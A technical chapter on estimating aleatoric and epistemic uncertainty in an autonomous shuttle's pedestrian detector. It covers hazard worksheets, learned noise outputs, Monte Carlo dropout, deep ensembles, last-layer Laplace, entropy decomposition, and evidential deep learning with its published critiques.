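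Aravantinos and Schlicht connect uncertainty to diagnostic coverage, an established safety measure defined as the share of faults that a monitor detects. The shuttle's reported uncertainty flags 80 of 100 wrong outputs, so its coverage is 80%. The 20 errors it misses sound much less serious when reported as a remaining error rate of 0.2% than as one missed fault in five.

The engineers could raise the threshold to 95%. Suppose this reduces confident errors from 20 to 8 and increases cases of needless caution from 600 to 1,400. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on which errors it prevents. If the original 20 included three pedestrians reported as background with 97% confidence, those three would remain, so the change would cut confident errors by more than half but prevent none of the errors that matter most.

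Needless caution also has drawbacks. It reduces availability, because a shuttle that keeps stopping provides a poor bus service. Braking can also cause a collision. Suppose a car follows the shuttle at the same speed, 8 m behind, and the shuttle brakes at 3 m/s² for a post. The driver behind takes 1.5 s to react and then brakes no harder than the shuttle. The car hits the shuttle with a speed difference of 4.5 m/s (about 16 km/h). Standing passengers may fall even if no car is following.

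Both mismatches affect judgement when the recipient is a person. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for evaluating the advice that language models give in industry, warns that confident wrong advice can encourage people to rely too much on automation, and that they may ignore correct advice given with too little confidence.

### What the system does with high uncertainty

High uncertainty is a state the system has to handle, and it harms people only if the system reacts badly or fails to react. Aravantinos and Schlicht therefore treat uncertainty estimation as a way to detect faults at run time and leave the reaction as a separate design task.

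At dusk, the detector outputs "0.6 pedestrian" for an ambiguous shape 35 m ahead. One planner discards every object below 0.7, so it treats the road as empty. Another makes an emergency stop and risks a collision from behind. A third slows to 4 m/s, which takes 12 m including the reaction time. The vehicle is then 23 m from the shape and needs only 4.7 m to stop, so it has time to get a better view. The detector's output and uncertainty are identical in all three cases, but the consequence ranges from a serious hazard with the first planner to a short delay with the third.

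The Uber crash shows how much the system's reaction to uncertainty matters. The software repeatedly changed its classification of Herzberg, which was a visible sign of uncertainty. Molloy and McDermid report that it discarded her movement history each time. At one point it predicted that she would move along the left-turn lanes, when she was crossing the road.

Basing the size of the reaction on uncertainty alone is also risky. In *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis*, the detector had a mean confidence of 0.870 for people, at a mean distance of 0.91 m, and 0.613 for cabinets, at 1.00 m. If the robots had kept further away from objects detected with lower confidence, they would have given cabinets more room than people. The detector was not necessarily at fault, since people may be easier to recognise. Its confidence applied to the label and did not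 measure how much harm a collision would cause.

### How either kind can stay hidden

A detector's output can hide both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. The pedestrian in the carnival costume is unlike anything in the training images, but a network can still output "background" with 97% confidence, which hides epistemic uncertainty. Labelling can hide aleatoric uncertainty. Of the foggy images, 30% show a pedestrian, but if the labelling guide requires annotators to choose "post" whenever they are in doubt, every one of those images gets that label. The detector then learns to report "post" with near certainty, and its output does not reflect the 30% chance of a pedestrian.

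A confident error requires a wrong output and a missing warning at the same time. A single gap in the training data can cause both, so multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent can make the combination seem rarer than it is. The 80% coverage in the shuttle's table is an average, and coverage could be close to zero for people in costumes.

Chambers raises a similar problem in an analysis of protective layers for the factory vehicle. The starting event is a navigation error that occurs 0.1 times a year. Four layers of protection fail with probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.1, which gives

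0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁶ collisions a year,

against a target of 10⁻⁵. The first layer is the vehicle's own anomaly detection, and Chambers notes that it may fail together with the main system if both learned from similar data. If it always did, the layer would provide no protection and the result would be 10⁻⁵, with no margin left.

### Five rows for the shuttle

The worksheet below covers five situations. "Estimator" means any method that computes the detector's uncertainty, and "contested" marks the rows where competent analysts could disagree about the kind of uncertainty.

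| Situation | Deviation | Cause | Kind of uncertainty | Would an estimator show it? | Consequence | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Other than: reports a pedestrian as a post | Too little detail in the image | Aleatoric for this design | Yes, if the training data included such images with accurate labels | The shuttle drives on, or brakes for many posts | Does the 30% share of pedestrians hold on this route? |
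| Occlusion | Late: first reports a pedestrian at 10 m | A parked van hides the person | Contested | Probably not: no object, so no figure | Impact at about 5 m/s | Must the detector report areas that it cannot see? |
| Unfamiliar costume | No: reports a pedestrian as background | No similar clothing in the training images | Epistemic | It should, but it may not | The shuttle does not brake | Does uncertainty rise for costumes that engineers kept out of training? |
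| Systematic mislabelling | Other than: reports a road worker as a static object | Annotators labelled workers behind barriers as part of the barrier | Contested | No | The planner expects no movement and passes too close | Has anyone independent rechecked the labels? |
| New road layout | None in the detector: reports the person correctly | Roadworks moved the lane onto a strip that the planner's map shows as pavement | Contested | Probably not | The planner ignores a person in its path | How does the planner learn that the layout has changed? |

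The fog row keeps its label from the earlier record, but it would also need an epistemic entry if the training set contained few foggy images. The costume row is the simplest, since training on images of people in similar costumes should reduce the uncertainty.

For the occlusion row, one analyst could call the uncertainty aleatoric, because more training won't let a camera see through a van. Another could call it epistemic if the town is willing to mount a camera on the far side of the street. A third could object that the detector is not uncertain at all, because its task is to report visible pedestrians and none is visible. The third analyst has found a gap in the requirements, which don't make any component responsible for the space behind the van. A planner that receives no objects will drive past that space at full speed.

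Mislabelling is harder to classify because its effect depends on the pattern of the errors. If annotators mislabel 5% of road workers at random, a well-trained detector will report about 5% doubt when it detects one. The National Academies count mislabelled images as a source of aleatoric uncertainty, which fits this case. If annotators mislabel every worker who stands behind a barrier, the labels are consistent, so the detector learns them and reports no doubt. Correct labels would remove the error, which makes it epistemic under Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's definition. Whichever category the team chooses, these labels give an estimator trained on them no basis for reporting high uncertainty. Testing will not reveal the problem either if the same annotators labelled the test images, because the detector's wrong answers will match the wrong labels.

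In the last row, the detector is working properly. *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) describes a similar case, in which a lane-keeping system accurately measures its distance to lane markings that no longer apply because of roadworks. The paper calls this mode "expected and accurate" and attributes it to conditions that the developers left out of the training data, which would make the uncertainty epistemic. An analyst could equally say that nothing about the shuttle detector's output is uncertain, and that the knowledge is missing from the planner's map. A HAZOP study that looks only for departures from intent at the detector will miss this hazard. To find it, the team has to apply "other than" to the map at the planner's node.

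## Estimating both kinds with Bayesian networks and ensembles

A hazard worksheet can include the question of whether an estimator would reveal a problem. The answer depends on how the estimator works. The most established approach estimates the two kinds of uncertainty separately. A network learns to estimate the noise in each input, which gives the aleatoric part. Engineers then measure how much the outputs of several versions of the network differ, which gives the epistemic part.

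### Learning how noisy an input is

A network that estimates distance normally has a single output, ŷ. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, added a second output, s, the natural logarithm of the predicted variance. For an example whose true distance is y, the loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) is

½ exp(−s)(y − ŷ)² + ½ s.

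Apart from a constant, this loss is the negative log-probability of y under a normal distribution with mean ŷ and variance exp(s). The exp(−s) factor divides the squared error by the predicted variance, so errors add less to the loss where the network predicts a lot of noise. The ½s term increases the loss as the predicted variance grows, which stops the network from predicting high noise everywhere. Predicting the logarithm of the variance, s, keeps the variance positive and avoids division by zero.

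Suppose the shuttle's distance estimates in light fog have a mean squared error of 4 m². If the network predicts a variance of 1 m² for these images, the average loss is 2.0. If it predicts 100 m², the loss is 2.3. The lowest possible loss, 1.2, comes from predicting 4 m², the mean squared error. The engineers therefore label images only with true distances, not with uncertainties, because minimising the loss moves the predicted variance towards the size of the errors that remain.

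The loss is the same whatever causes those errors, which is a problem for hazard analysis. Van Katwyk and Bergen (2025), in *HybridFlow*, draw on work by Seitzer and colleagues to explain that the loss is appropriate only if noise causes all the error. Suppose the shuttle's network has not learned how a hill changes apparent distance, and its estimates on one steep street are off by 6 m. The network learns to predict a variance of 36 m² there, so the engineers record epistemic uncertainty as aleatoric. The large variance also divides the weight of those errors by 36, so training does less to correct them.

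Van Katwyk and Bergen train two models. One is a normalizing flow, which reshapes a bell curve into a more complicated distribution. It estimates aleatoric uncertainty by learning the spread of outputs for each input. The other makes the prediction and estimates epistemic uncertainty, for example with an ensemble. On depth estimation, standard regression datasets and an ice sheet simulation, this improved on earlier methods that estimate both kinds. Because the flow also learns from limited data, its noise estimate can still include error from a poor fit.

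For a classifier, Kendall and Gal put the noise on the logits, the raw scores that softmax turns into probabilities. The network outputs a score f and a noise level σ for each class. The software draws many noisy scores, f + σε, where ε follows a standard normal distribution, converts each draw to probabilities and averages them. The loss is the negative logarithm of the average probability of the correct class. The draws add little time because the network runs only once.

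For example, if the score for "pedestrian" exceeds the score for "post" by 3, the probability of a pedestrian is 95%. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 3 to that difference lowers the average probability to about 80%. The noise reduces the loss from 3.0 to 1.6 when the label is "post" and increases it from 0.05 to 0.22 when the label is "pedestrian". Over a group of similar images, this much noise therefore lowers the average loss if more than about 11% of the labels are "post".

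### Why nobody can compute the posterior exactly

The noise output does not show whether the network has learned enough. To estimate that, Bayesian methods treat the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) as unknown quantities. For the bent coin, the unknown was a single number, the probability of heads, and every toss narrowed the range of plausible values. For a network with weights W and training data D, Bayes' rule gives

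p(W | D) = p(D | W) p(W) / p(D).

The prior, p(W), describes how plausible the weights are before training, and p(D | W) measures how well they explain the data. The result, p(W | D), is the posterior. A Bayesian network makes a prediction by averaging over all possible weights in proportion to their posterior probability:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, W) p(W | D) dW.

Computing the posterior requires p(D), the integral of p(D | W) p(W) over every possible setting of the weights. This integral has no closed-form solution for a deep network, and there are too many settings to try them all. A network with a million weights would have 2 to the power of a million settings even if each weight could take only two values. Practical methods therefore average over a few plausible networks or approximate the posterior with a simpler distribution.

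### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of a network's units at each step so that the units depend less on one another. Gal and Ghahramani (2015) proved in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* that this training also fits an approximate posterior for a related model called a deep Gaussian process. Engineers can therefore leave dropout on at run time and pass the same frame through the network many times, with different units off each time. The average output is the prediction, and the spread between passes is the epistemic uncertainty. A network that already uses dropout needs no retraining.

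Kendall and Gal used 50 repeated passes, which made one of their networks about 50 times slower. At 150 ms per pass, one image would take 7.5 s, during which the shuttle would travel 60 m. Gal and Ghahramani point out that the passes can run simultaneously, but Kendall and Gal found this difficult because graphics card memory was limited.

*Bayesian Deep Neural Networks for Supervised Learning of Single-View Depth* (Rodríguez-Puigvert, Martínez-Cantín and Civera, 2021) reports only 3–4 ms per pass on newer hardware and no noticeable improvement beyond 32 passes. At 32 passes, each frame takes roughly 0.1 s, during which the shuttle travels about 1 m. The paper also reports that dropout worked better throughout the encoder, the part of the network that extracts features, than in the decoder or in the whole network.

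The Bayesian interpretation of the spread is less clearly justified. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, doubted it where engineers fix the dropout rate in advance, because a sensible approximation to the posterior has to depend on the training data. *Unreliable Uncertainty Estimates with Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025) tested the method on simple regression problems, where it could be compared with more accurate approximations. The spread was sometimes smaller away from the training data than near it, while the more accurate methods gave the opposite result. If this happened in the shuttle, the detector would report less uncertainty in unfamiliar situations than in familiar ones.

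### Deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed a simpler method. Engineers train the same architecture several times (five by default), each time with different random starting weights and a different order of examples. At run time, every trained network processes the frame, and the software averages their outputs.

Each member trains on the full dataset. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that training each member on its own random resample made their results worse. Resampling adds variety, but each resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.

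On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, a single network misclassified 22.2% of test images. An ensemble of five networks reduced this to 19.1% and an ensemble of ten to 18.7%, so most of the gain came from the first five. In another experiment, networks trained on handwritten digits were tested on letters. Monte Carlo dropout assigned some letters to a digit with high confidence, while the ensemble's entropy rose much more as the number of members grew.

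An ensemble of five networks needs five times the training, storage and computation of one network. Rodríguez-Puigvert and colleagues needed about 1 GB for an ensemble of 18, compared with 56 MB for a dropout network. Running the networks in parallel saves time but not computation.

According to *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), deep ensembles are widely regarded as the state of the art for large models. However, when Bench, Pfeffer and colleagues (2025) compared eight methods, including ensembles and dropout, in *A Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification Techniques in Deep Learning*, the best method depended on the task, how uncertainty was expressed and how quality was measured. They used blood pressure and heart rhythm data from optical pulse sensors.

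### Last-layer Laplace

The Laplace approximation starts from one trained network and asks how far its weights could move before they fitted the data noticeably worse. The cheapest version does this only for the last layer:

1. Train the network as usual, then freeze every layer except the last.
2. Calculate how sharply the training loss curves around the last layer's weights. A matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian H, holds the result.
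3. Replace the posterior with a bell curve centred on the trained weights, with covariance H⁻¹.
4. At run time, pass the frame through the network once and calculate the spread of the output from that bell curve.

For a single weight, the variance is 1 divided by the curvature. A curvature of 100 gives a standard deviation of 0.1 and a curvature of 4 gives 0.5, so the data constrain the weight more tightly when the curvature is higher. Restricting the method to the last layer keeps the Hessian manageable. The Hessian of a network with a million weights has a trillion entries, while that of a last layer with 512 inputs and three classes has about 2.4 million.

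In *Laplace Redux*, Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021) found that the Laplace approximation added almost nothing to the running time of a single network, whereas an ensemble and two other Bayesian methods took two to five times as long. They also trained networks on small photographs from ten classes and tested them on unfamiliar images. Average confidence on those images was 76% for a single network, 69% with Laplace and 65% with an ensemble. For hazard analysis, it matters more whether unfamiliar images get lower confidence than familiar ones. When one image of each kind was picked at random, the unfamiliar one got lower confidence 92.1% of the time with the single network, 92.2% with Laplace and 94.0% with the ensemble. Laplace therefore made the network less overconfident but not noticeably better at distinguishing unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

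Freezing the earlier layers also means that if the carnival costume produces the same features as a hedge, the last layer's uncertainty is identical for both. The bell curve covers only one mode, a region of weights that fit the data well. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) warns that common approximations confined to one mode systematically underestimate epistemic uncertainty. Daxberger and colleagues accept that their method is local, but argue from their results that this may matter less in practice than expected.

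This table compares the costs for the shuttle, assuming 4 ms per pass and passes that run one after another:

| Method | Extra preparation | Networks stored | Passes per frame | Time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned noise only | A second output | 1 | 1 | 4 ms |
| Monte Carlo dropout | None if the network already uses dropout | 1 | 32 | 128 ms |
| Deep ensemble | Four more training runs | 5 | 5 | 20 ms |
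| Last-layer Laplace | Curvature calculation on the training data | 1, plus a matrix | 1 | Just over 4 ms |

### Splitting the variance

Dropout passes, ensemble members and draws from a Laplace posterior each form a set of plausible networks. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) derives two ways to split the uncertainty of such a set, one for variance and one for entropy.

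Suppose there are M members, and member m predicts a distance with mean μₘ and variance σₘ². The combined prediction gives each member equal weight, so its mean μ̄ is the average of the μₘ. A variance is the mean of the square minus the square of the mean, and the mean square for member m is σₘ² + μₘ². The total variance is therefore

(1/M) Σ (σₘ² + μₘ²) − μ̄² = (1/M) Σ σₘ² + [(1/M) Σ μₘ² − μ̄²].

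The mean of the ensemble members' predicted variances, (1/M) Σ σₘ², is the aleatoric part, and the variance of their predicted means is the epistemic part.

For one pedestrian, four ensemble members estimate distances of 16, 18, 18 and 20 m, each with a variance of 4 m². The mean is 18 m, the aleatoric part is 4 m² and the epistemic part is 2 m². The total variance is 6 m², a standard deviation of 2.4 m. With the aleatoric part alone, the chance that the pedestrian is inside the 14.7 m stopping distance is about 5%. Including the epistemic part raises it to about 9%, if a normal distribution describes the combined prediction well enough.

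### Splitting the entropy

For class probabilities, let pₘ be member m's list of probabilities and p̄ the average list. The entropy decomposition is

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(pₘ) + I.

H(p̄) is the total uncertainty, the members' average entropy is the aleatoric part, and I is the epistemic part. Subtracting the average entropy from the total gives

I = (1/M) Σₘ Σₖ pₘₖ log₂(pₘₖ / p̄ₖ),

where k runs over the classes. This is the average divergence of the members from their own mean. It is never negative, and it is zero only when all members output the same probabilities. Statisticians call I the mutual information between the answer and the weights, because it is also the number of bits that the true answer would reveal, on average, about which member is right. An image with a high I is therefore a good candidate for labelling.

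Depeweg and colleagues tested the entropy split on 750 artificial data points whose noise varied with the input. The epistemic part was highest where data were scarce, but the total uncertainty did not reveal those regions. In a simulated control problem, however, the epistemic part was highest where the system was hard to learn, not where data were scarcest. The split also depended on how they approximated the posterior. One setting matched the result of a computationally intensive reference method, but others, including a standard variational approximation, did not. An analyst should therefore record the approximation used along with the aleatoric and epistemic estimates.

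### Four members and one pedestrian

Here four ensemble members each output the probability that an object is a pedestrian rather than background. Entropies are in bits.

| Members' outputs | Average | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 (a pedestrian is present) | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

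When all four members output 0.5, their predictions all indicate that the image is ambiguous. When two output 0.99 and two output 0.01, each prediction is nearly certain, but the predictions conflict. The average is 0.5 in both cases, so a planner that uses only the average will react the same way. Engineers need to distinguish the two cases later, when they decide between a better sensor and more training images.

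The split ensemble's 0.08 bits of aleatoric uncertainty is an average of the members' own noise estimates and does not show that the image is clear. If the image is clear, at least two of the members are badly wrong. The true probability could also be 0.5, which would make the real aleatoric uncertainty 1 bit. *JUCAL* (2026), which presents a method for calibrating ensembles, describes the same two patterns and recommends reading outputs in opposite corners simply as high epistemic uncertainty.

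When all four members output 0.01 and a pedestrian is present, the ensemble makes a confident error. The total uncertainty is only 0.08 bits and the epistemic part is zero, so neither figure gives the planner reason to slow down. If one member had output 0.99 instead, the average would have been about 0.26 and the epistemic part 0.74 bits.

### When members share an error

*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) points out that ensemble members share the same architecture and training data and differ only in their random seed. Members disagree where the training data leave the answer open and different random starts lead to different answers. Haußmann and colleagues divide epistemic uncertainty into four sources: variation between training runs, limited data, a model class that cannot represent the truth, and a shift to new conditions. Changing the seed directly varies only the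 training run. Whether the members' disagreement also grows with the other three sources depends on the case.

In the experiment with digits and letters, the ensemble members agreed most about the letter I, which looks like the digit 1. An unfamiliar input can therefore produce agreement if it resembles something familiar, as a person in a tall grey costume might resemble a bollard.

How much ensemble members disagree also depends on the type of network. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) studied networks that process data structured as linked nodes. Members with different weights converged to nearly the same function. In the classification tasks, epistemic uncertainty rarely exceeded a tenth of the maximum possible entropy. The members' predictions in these tasks still agreed when the inputs shifted and errors grew.

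*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar effect in language models that judge the quality of answers. Two judges that differed only in their training seed had an error correlation of 0.36–0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second of these judges was worth only 0.11 of an independent one. Neither result comes from a pedestrian detector, so the shuttle's engineers would have to measure the correlation for their own ensemble.

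They can begin by listing what the members have in common:

| Shared by all members | Error they could make together | A way to vary it |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | Reporting people in costumes as background | Different image collections, possibly at a cost in accuracy |
| Labels | Reporting road workers behind barriers as static objects | A second team labels the images for some members |
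| Architecture and image size | Missing a figure that shrinks to 3 pixels | Full-size images for some members |
| Camera calibration | Overestimating every distance by 10% | Comparison with a lidar measurement |

### Cheaper and more faithful estimates

Much recent work tries to get an ensemble's benefits with less memory and computation, usually by letting members share weights. In BatchEnsemble, all members share one large weight matrix per layer, and each member adjusts it with two short vectors. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, five members need about 1.01 million weights instead of 5 million. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) found that BatchEnsemble behaved much like a single network. It showed little epistemic uncertainty and was no better than a single network at detecting out-of-distribution inputs.

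*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) examined an ensemble that predicts a robot's movements and whose members share most of their layers but have separate outputs. Replacing it with five independent networks improved the ratio of error to spread by a factor of 2.0 on the main test. But the independent networks had 3.5 times as many weights in total, and at equal size the improvement was too small for the experiment to confirm. The paper adds that the spread between members cannot estimate error that comes from an inadequate model.

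Variety among ensemble members appears to matter more than their number. In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), several output heads share one language model. Five heads with different settings gave a better epistemic signal than fifteen with identical settings. Disagreement between heads could not replace the aleatoric estimate, which had to be trained on real disagreement between human annotators.

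*CLAPS* (2025) uses a single network instead of an ensemble. It combines last-layer Laplace with a learned noise output to estimate both kinds of uncertainty for numerical predictions such as distance. *JUCAL* keeps the ensemble but calibrates the two kinds separately, which is useful if, for example, the members estimate noise well but disagree too little. It cannot help when all four members output 0.01 for a pedestrian, because there is no disagreement to rescale.

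## Estimating uncertainty in a single pass: evidential and distance-based methods

If the shuttle's camera takes 30 frames a second, the detector has 33 ms for each. At 4 ms per pass, an ensemble of five fits into that time, but 32 dropout passes would take 128 ms, so the detector would process only about one frame in four. With a larger network that takes 15 ms per pass, even the ensemble would take 75 ms. A single-pass method can use the full 33 ms for one more accurate network. Hayta, Laus and colleagues (2026), in *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning*, also want a single pass for embedded sensors because computing power is scarce there.

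Like last-layer Laplace, evidential and distance-based methods estimate uncertainty in a single pass. Evidential methods train a network to output a distribution over predictions, while distance-based methods measure how far an input lies from the training data.

### Evidential classification

A softmax classifier outputs one list of probabilities. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, replaced the softmax layer with one that outputs an amount of evidence eₖ ≥ 0 for each of K classes. Adding 1 to each amount gives the parameters αₖ of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of probabilities. With S as the sum of the parameters:

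- the predicted probability of class k is αₖ/S;
- the belief assigned to class k is eₖ/S;
- the belief left unassigned, often called vacuity, is K/S.

The beliefs and the vacuity add up to 1. With ten classes and 40 units of evidence for one of them, S is 50, so the belief in that class is 0.8 and the vacuity is 0.2.

Here are three outputs for an object that is either a pedestrian or a post:

| Parameters (pedestrian, post) | Predicted probability of a pedestrian | 95% range for that probability | Vacuity K/S | Epistemic part by the entropy decomposition |
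|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.03 to 0.97 | 1 | 0.28 bits |
| (50, 50) | 0.5 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.007 bits |
| (99, 1) | 0.99 | 0.96 to 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.006 bits |

The outputs (1, 1) and (50, 50) both predict 0.5, but (1, 1) means the network has no evidence, while (50, 50) means it has plenty of evidence that the two classes are equally likely. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (2024) calls these patterns "balanced and uncertain" and "balanced and certain". An output with low vacuity can still be wrong. The output (99, 1) is a confident error if the object is a post, as is (1, 99) if the object is a pedestrian.

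The last two columns differ for (1, 1). Vacuity is at its maximum, but in the entropy decomposition only 0.28 of the 1 bit is epistemic, because most probabilities between 0 and 1 would leave the answer uncertain even if the true probability were known. An analyst therefore has to record which measure produced each figure.

For training, Sensoy and colleagues use the loss

Σₖ [(yₖ − p̂ₖ)² + p̂ₖ(1 − p̂ₖ)/(S + 1)],

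where p̂ₖ is the predicted probability and yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. They add a penalty for misleading evidence, meaning evidence for wrong classes. To calculate it, the software sets the correct class's parameter to 1 and measures how far the resulting Dirichlet distribution is from one with no evidence at all. If an image shows a post and the network outputs (5, 20), the software compares (5, 1) with (1, 1), which gives a penalty of 0.81. The output (1, 20) has no penalty. The weight of the penalty, λ, rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten rounds of training, so that the network does not settle too early on reporting no evidence for everything.

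### Evidential regression

Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, extended the idea to numerical outputs such as distance. Their network has four outputs, γ, ν, α and β, which describe a distribution over the mean μ and variance σ² of a bell curve. From these outputs the software calculates

- the prediction, E[μ] = γ;
- the aleatoric part, E[σ²] = β/(α − 1);
- the epistemic part, Var[μ] = β/(ν(α − 1)).

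The epistemic variance is the aleatoric variance divided by ν, which acts as a count of observations. For a pedestrian at 18 m, the outputs ν = 2, α = 3 and β = 8 give an aleatoric variance of 4 m² and an epistemic variance of 2 m², the same split as in the four-member ensemble example.

The loss has two terms. One measures how well the predicted distribution fits the true distance y. The other, λ|y − γ|(2ν + α), penalises high evidence when the prediction is wrong. Amini and colleagues report that λ = 0 makes the network overconfident and that too high a value inflates the uncertainty. They list tuning λ among the method's main limitations. On nine standard datasets, the method took 0.84–1.18 ms per prediction, compared with 2.93–3.80 ms for dropout and ensembles with five samples each.

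### No incentive to report ignorance

The main criticism is that training labels identify the class, such as "pedestrian" or "post", but not how much epistemic uncertainty the network should have about the image. Training therefore cannot correct a wrong estimate of that uncertainty in the way that it corrects a wrong class.

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, illustrated the consequences with a coin that lands heads in two of three tosses. Without a penalty, the loss is lowest when the learner puts all its weight on a probability of exactly 2/3, as if it had seen three million tosses. The reason can be seen in the loss of Sensoy and colleagues, whose second term shrinks as S grows. Claiming more evidence therefore always lowers the loss, however few examples there are.

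The penalty stops this, but its weight, λ, determines how much uncertainty the network outputs. Bengs and colleagues simulated a fair coin and measured the entropy of the learner's distribution on a scale from 0 (certainty) to 9.97 (no knowledge). After ten tosses, the entropy was 0 with λ = 0.00001, 7.4 with λ = 0.1 and almost 10 with λ = 10. With the two larger weights, it fell with more tosses but was still 1.6 (λ = 0.1) and 4.9 (λ = 10) after 100,000.

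The effect is large at weights used in practice. If half of a set of identical images show a pedestrian and the other half a post, a network could see enough of them to know the proportion exactly. Evidence for "pedestrian" counts as misleading whenever the label is "post", and vice versa. With λ = 1, the loss of Sensoy and colleagues is lowest at parameters of about (1.12, 1.12), a vacuity of 0.89. With λ = 0.01, it is lowest at about (25, 25), a vacuity of 0.04. The same proportion is therefore represented as almost unknown or almost certain, depending on λ. *probly* (2026), a software toolkit for uncertainty methods, uses both weights, 1 for one standard image collection and 0.01 for another.

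Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, found an error in the proofs of Bengs and colleagues but reached a similar conclusion by another route. For several common variants of the method, they proved that training drives each parameter towards

1 + p(k | x)/λ,

where p(k | x) is the true probability of class k. For the foggy images, 30% of which show a pedestrian, the target is (31, 71) with λ = 0.01 and (1.3, 1.7) with λ = 1. The number of training images does not appear in the formula. When Shen and colleagues trained such networks on more and more data, accuracy rose but the epistemic estimate stayed almost constant. The aleatoric estimate changed with λ, although the noise in the data was the same.

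In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) drew 100 fresh training sets from an artificial problem, trained an ordinary network on each and used the spread of the 100 predictions as the reference for epistemic uncertainty. The evidential networks' spread differed substantially from this reference, especially where there were no training data. Jürgens and colleagues describe the penalty as an "uncertainty budget" because λ fixes the total uncertainty over the training examples, whether or not that total matches what the network has yet to learn.

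### Why evidential regression seems to work

Evidential regression has a further problem, which Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, traced to its four outputs. The fit to the data depends only on γ, α and the combination β(1 + ν)/(να). These two outputs for the pedestrian at 18 m therefore fit any measured distance equally well:

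| ν | α | β | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 4 m² | 2 m² | 6 m² |
| 5 | 3 | 10 | 5 m² | 1 m² | 6 m² |

The data support the total variance, but only the penalty determines how it is split into aleatoric and epistemic parts. The penalty is smaller when ν is smaller, so for this fit and α, the loss keeps falling until ν approaches zero and all 6 m² count as epistemic, whatever the data.

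In practice, training stops well before that. Meinert and colleagues trained 50 networks on an artificial curve and tracked ν during training. Where the early errors were large, the penalty pushed ν down fast. As the fit improved, the push weakened and ν stayed low. The epistemic estimate mostly reflects how slowly the network learned each region. Slow learning is often a useful sign of difficulty, which explains why the method produces maps that look sensible. But noise also keeps errors large, so fog could raise the shuttle's epistemic estimate even if the network had nothing left to learn about fog. The aleatoric estimate was also wrong, peaking at about 0.7 when the true standard deviation of the noise was 3 everywhere.

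Meinert and colleagues suggest using √(β(1 + ν)/(να)) for the aleatoric part and 1/√ν for the epistemic part. They also suggest dividing the error in the penalty by the predicted noise. The aleatoric formula gives 2 m for both rows of the table. The epistemic formula gives 0.71 and 0.45, which are not in metres, so the planner cannot add them to a stopping distance.

### What survives the criticism

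The critics accept that evidential scores can still rank inputs usefully. Jürgens and colleagues point out that detecting out-of-distribution inputs requires only that unfamiliar inputs score higher than familiar ones. Shen and colleagues recommend treating the methods as out-of-distribution detectors. In their tests on small photographs, the smallest λ always gave the best detection, which makes sense for a detector but is unrelated to the network's epistemic uncertainty.

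The shuttle's engineers can use the order alone to choose which thousand images to label next. A rule such as "slow down when vacuity exceeds 0.2" also requires them to check on recorded drives what happens above and below 0.2, and to repeat the check after every retraining and every change to λ.

Defenders of the method now mostly make this narrower claim. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which applies the method to clicks on search results, accepts the critics' proofs and keeps the method as a heuristic, with a penalty and early stopping to prevent false certainty. Hayta and colleagues replaced the evidential loss with an ordinary loss on the predicted probabilities, and showed that the difference between the two losses shrinks as evidence grows. On a set of spoken commands, the simpler version was about as good at deciding which predictions to withhold. Their framework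 includes the ordinary softmax classifier as a special case. The ordinary loss makes the method easier to use, but it weakens the claim that the total evidence is meaningful, because it is the same for (2, 2) as for (200, 200).

In *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) give a Bayesian interpretation in which evidence acts as a number of imaginary observations and 1/λ sets how much each real observation counts. They acknowledge that the method uses a single setting of the network's weights, so its uncertainty estimate excludes uncertainty about those weights and may not vanish with more data.

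To restore that doubt, Shen and colleagues propose training several networks on random subsets of the data, then training one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. The evidential network still runs in a single pass, and its epistemic estimate does fall as data grow. However, training now includes all the work of training an ensemble.

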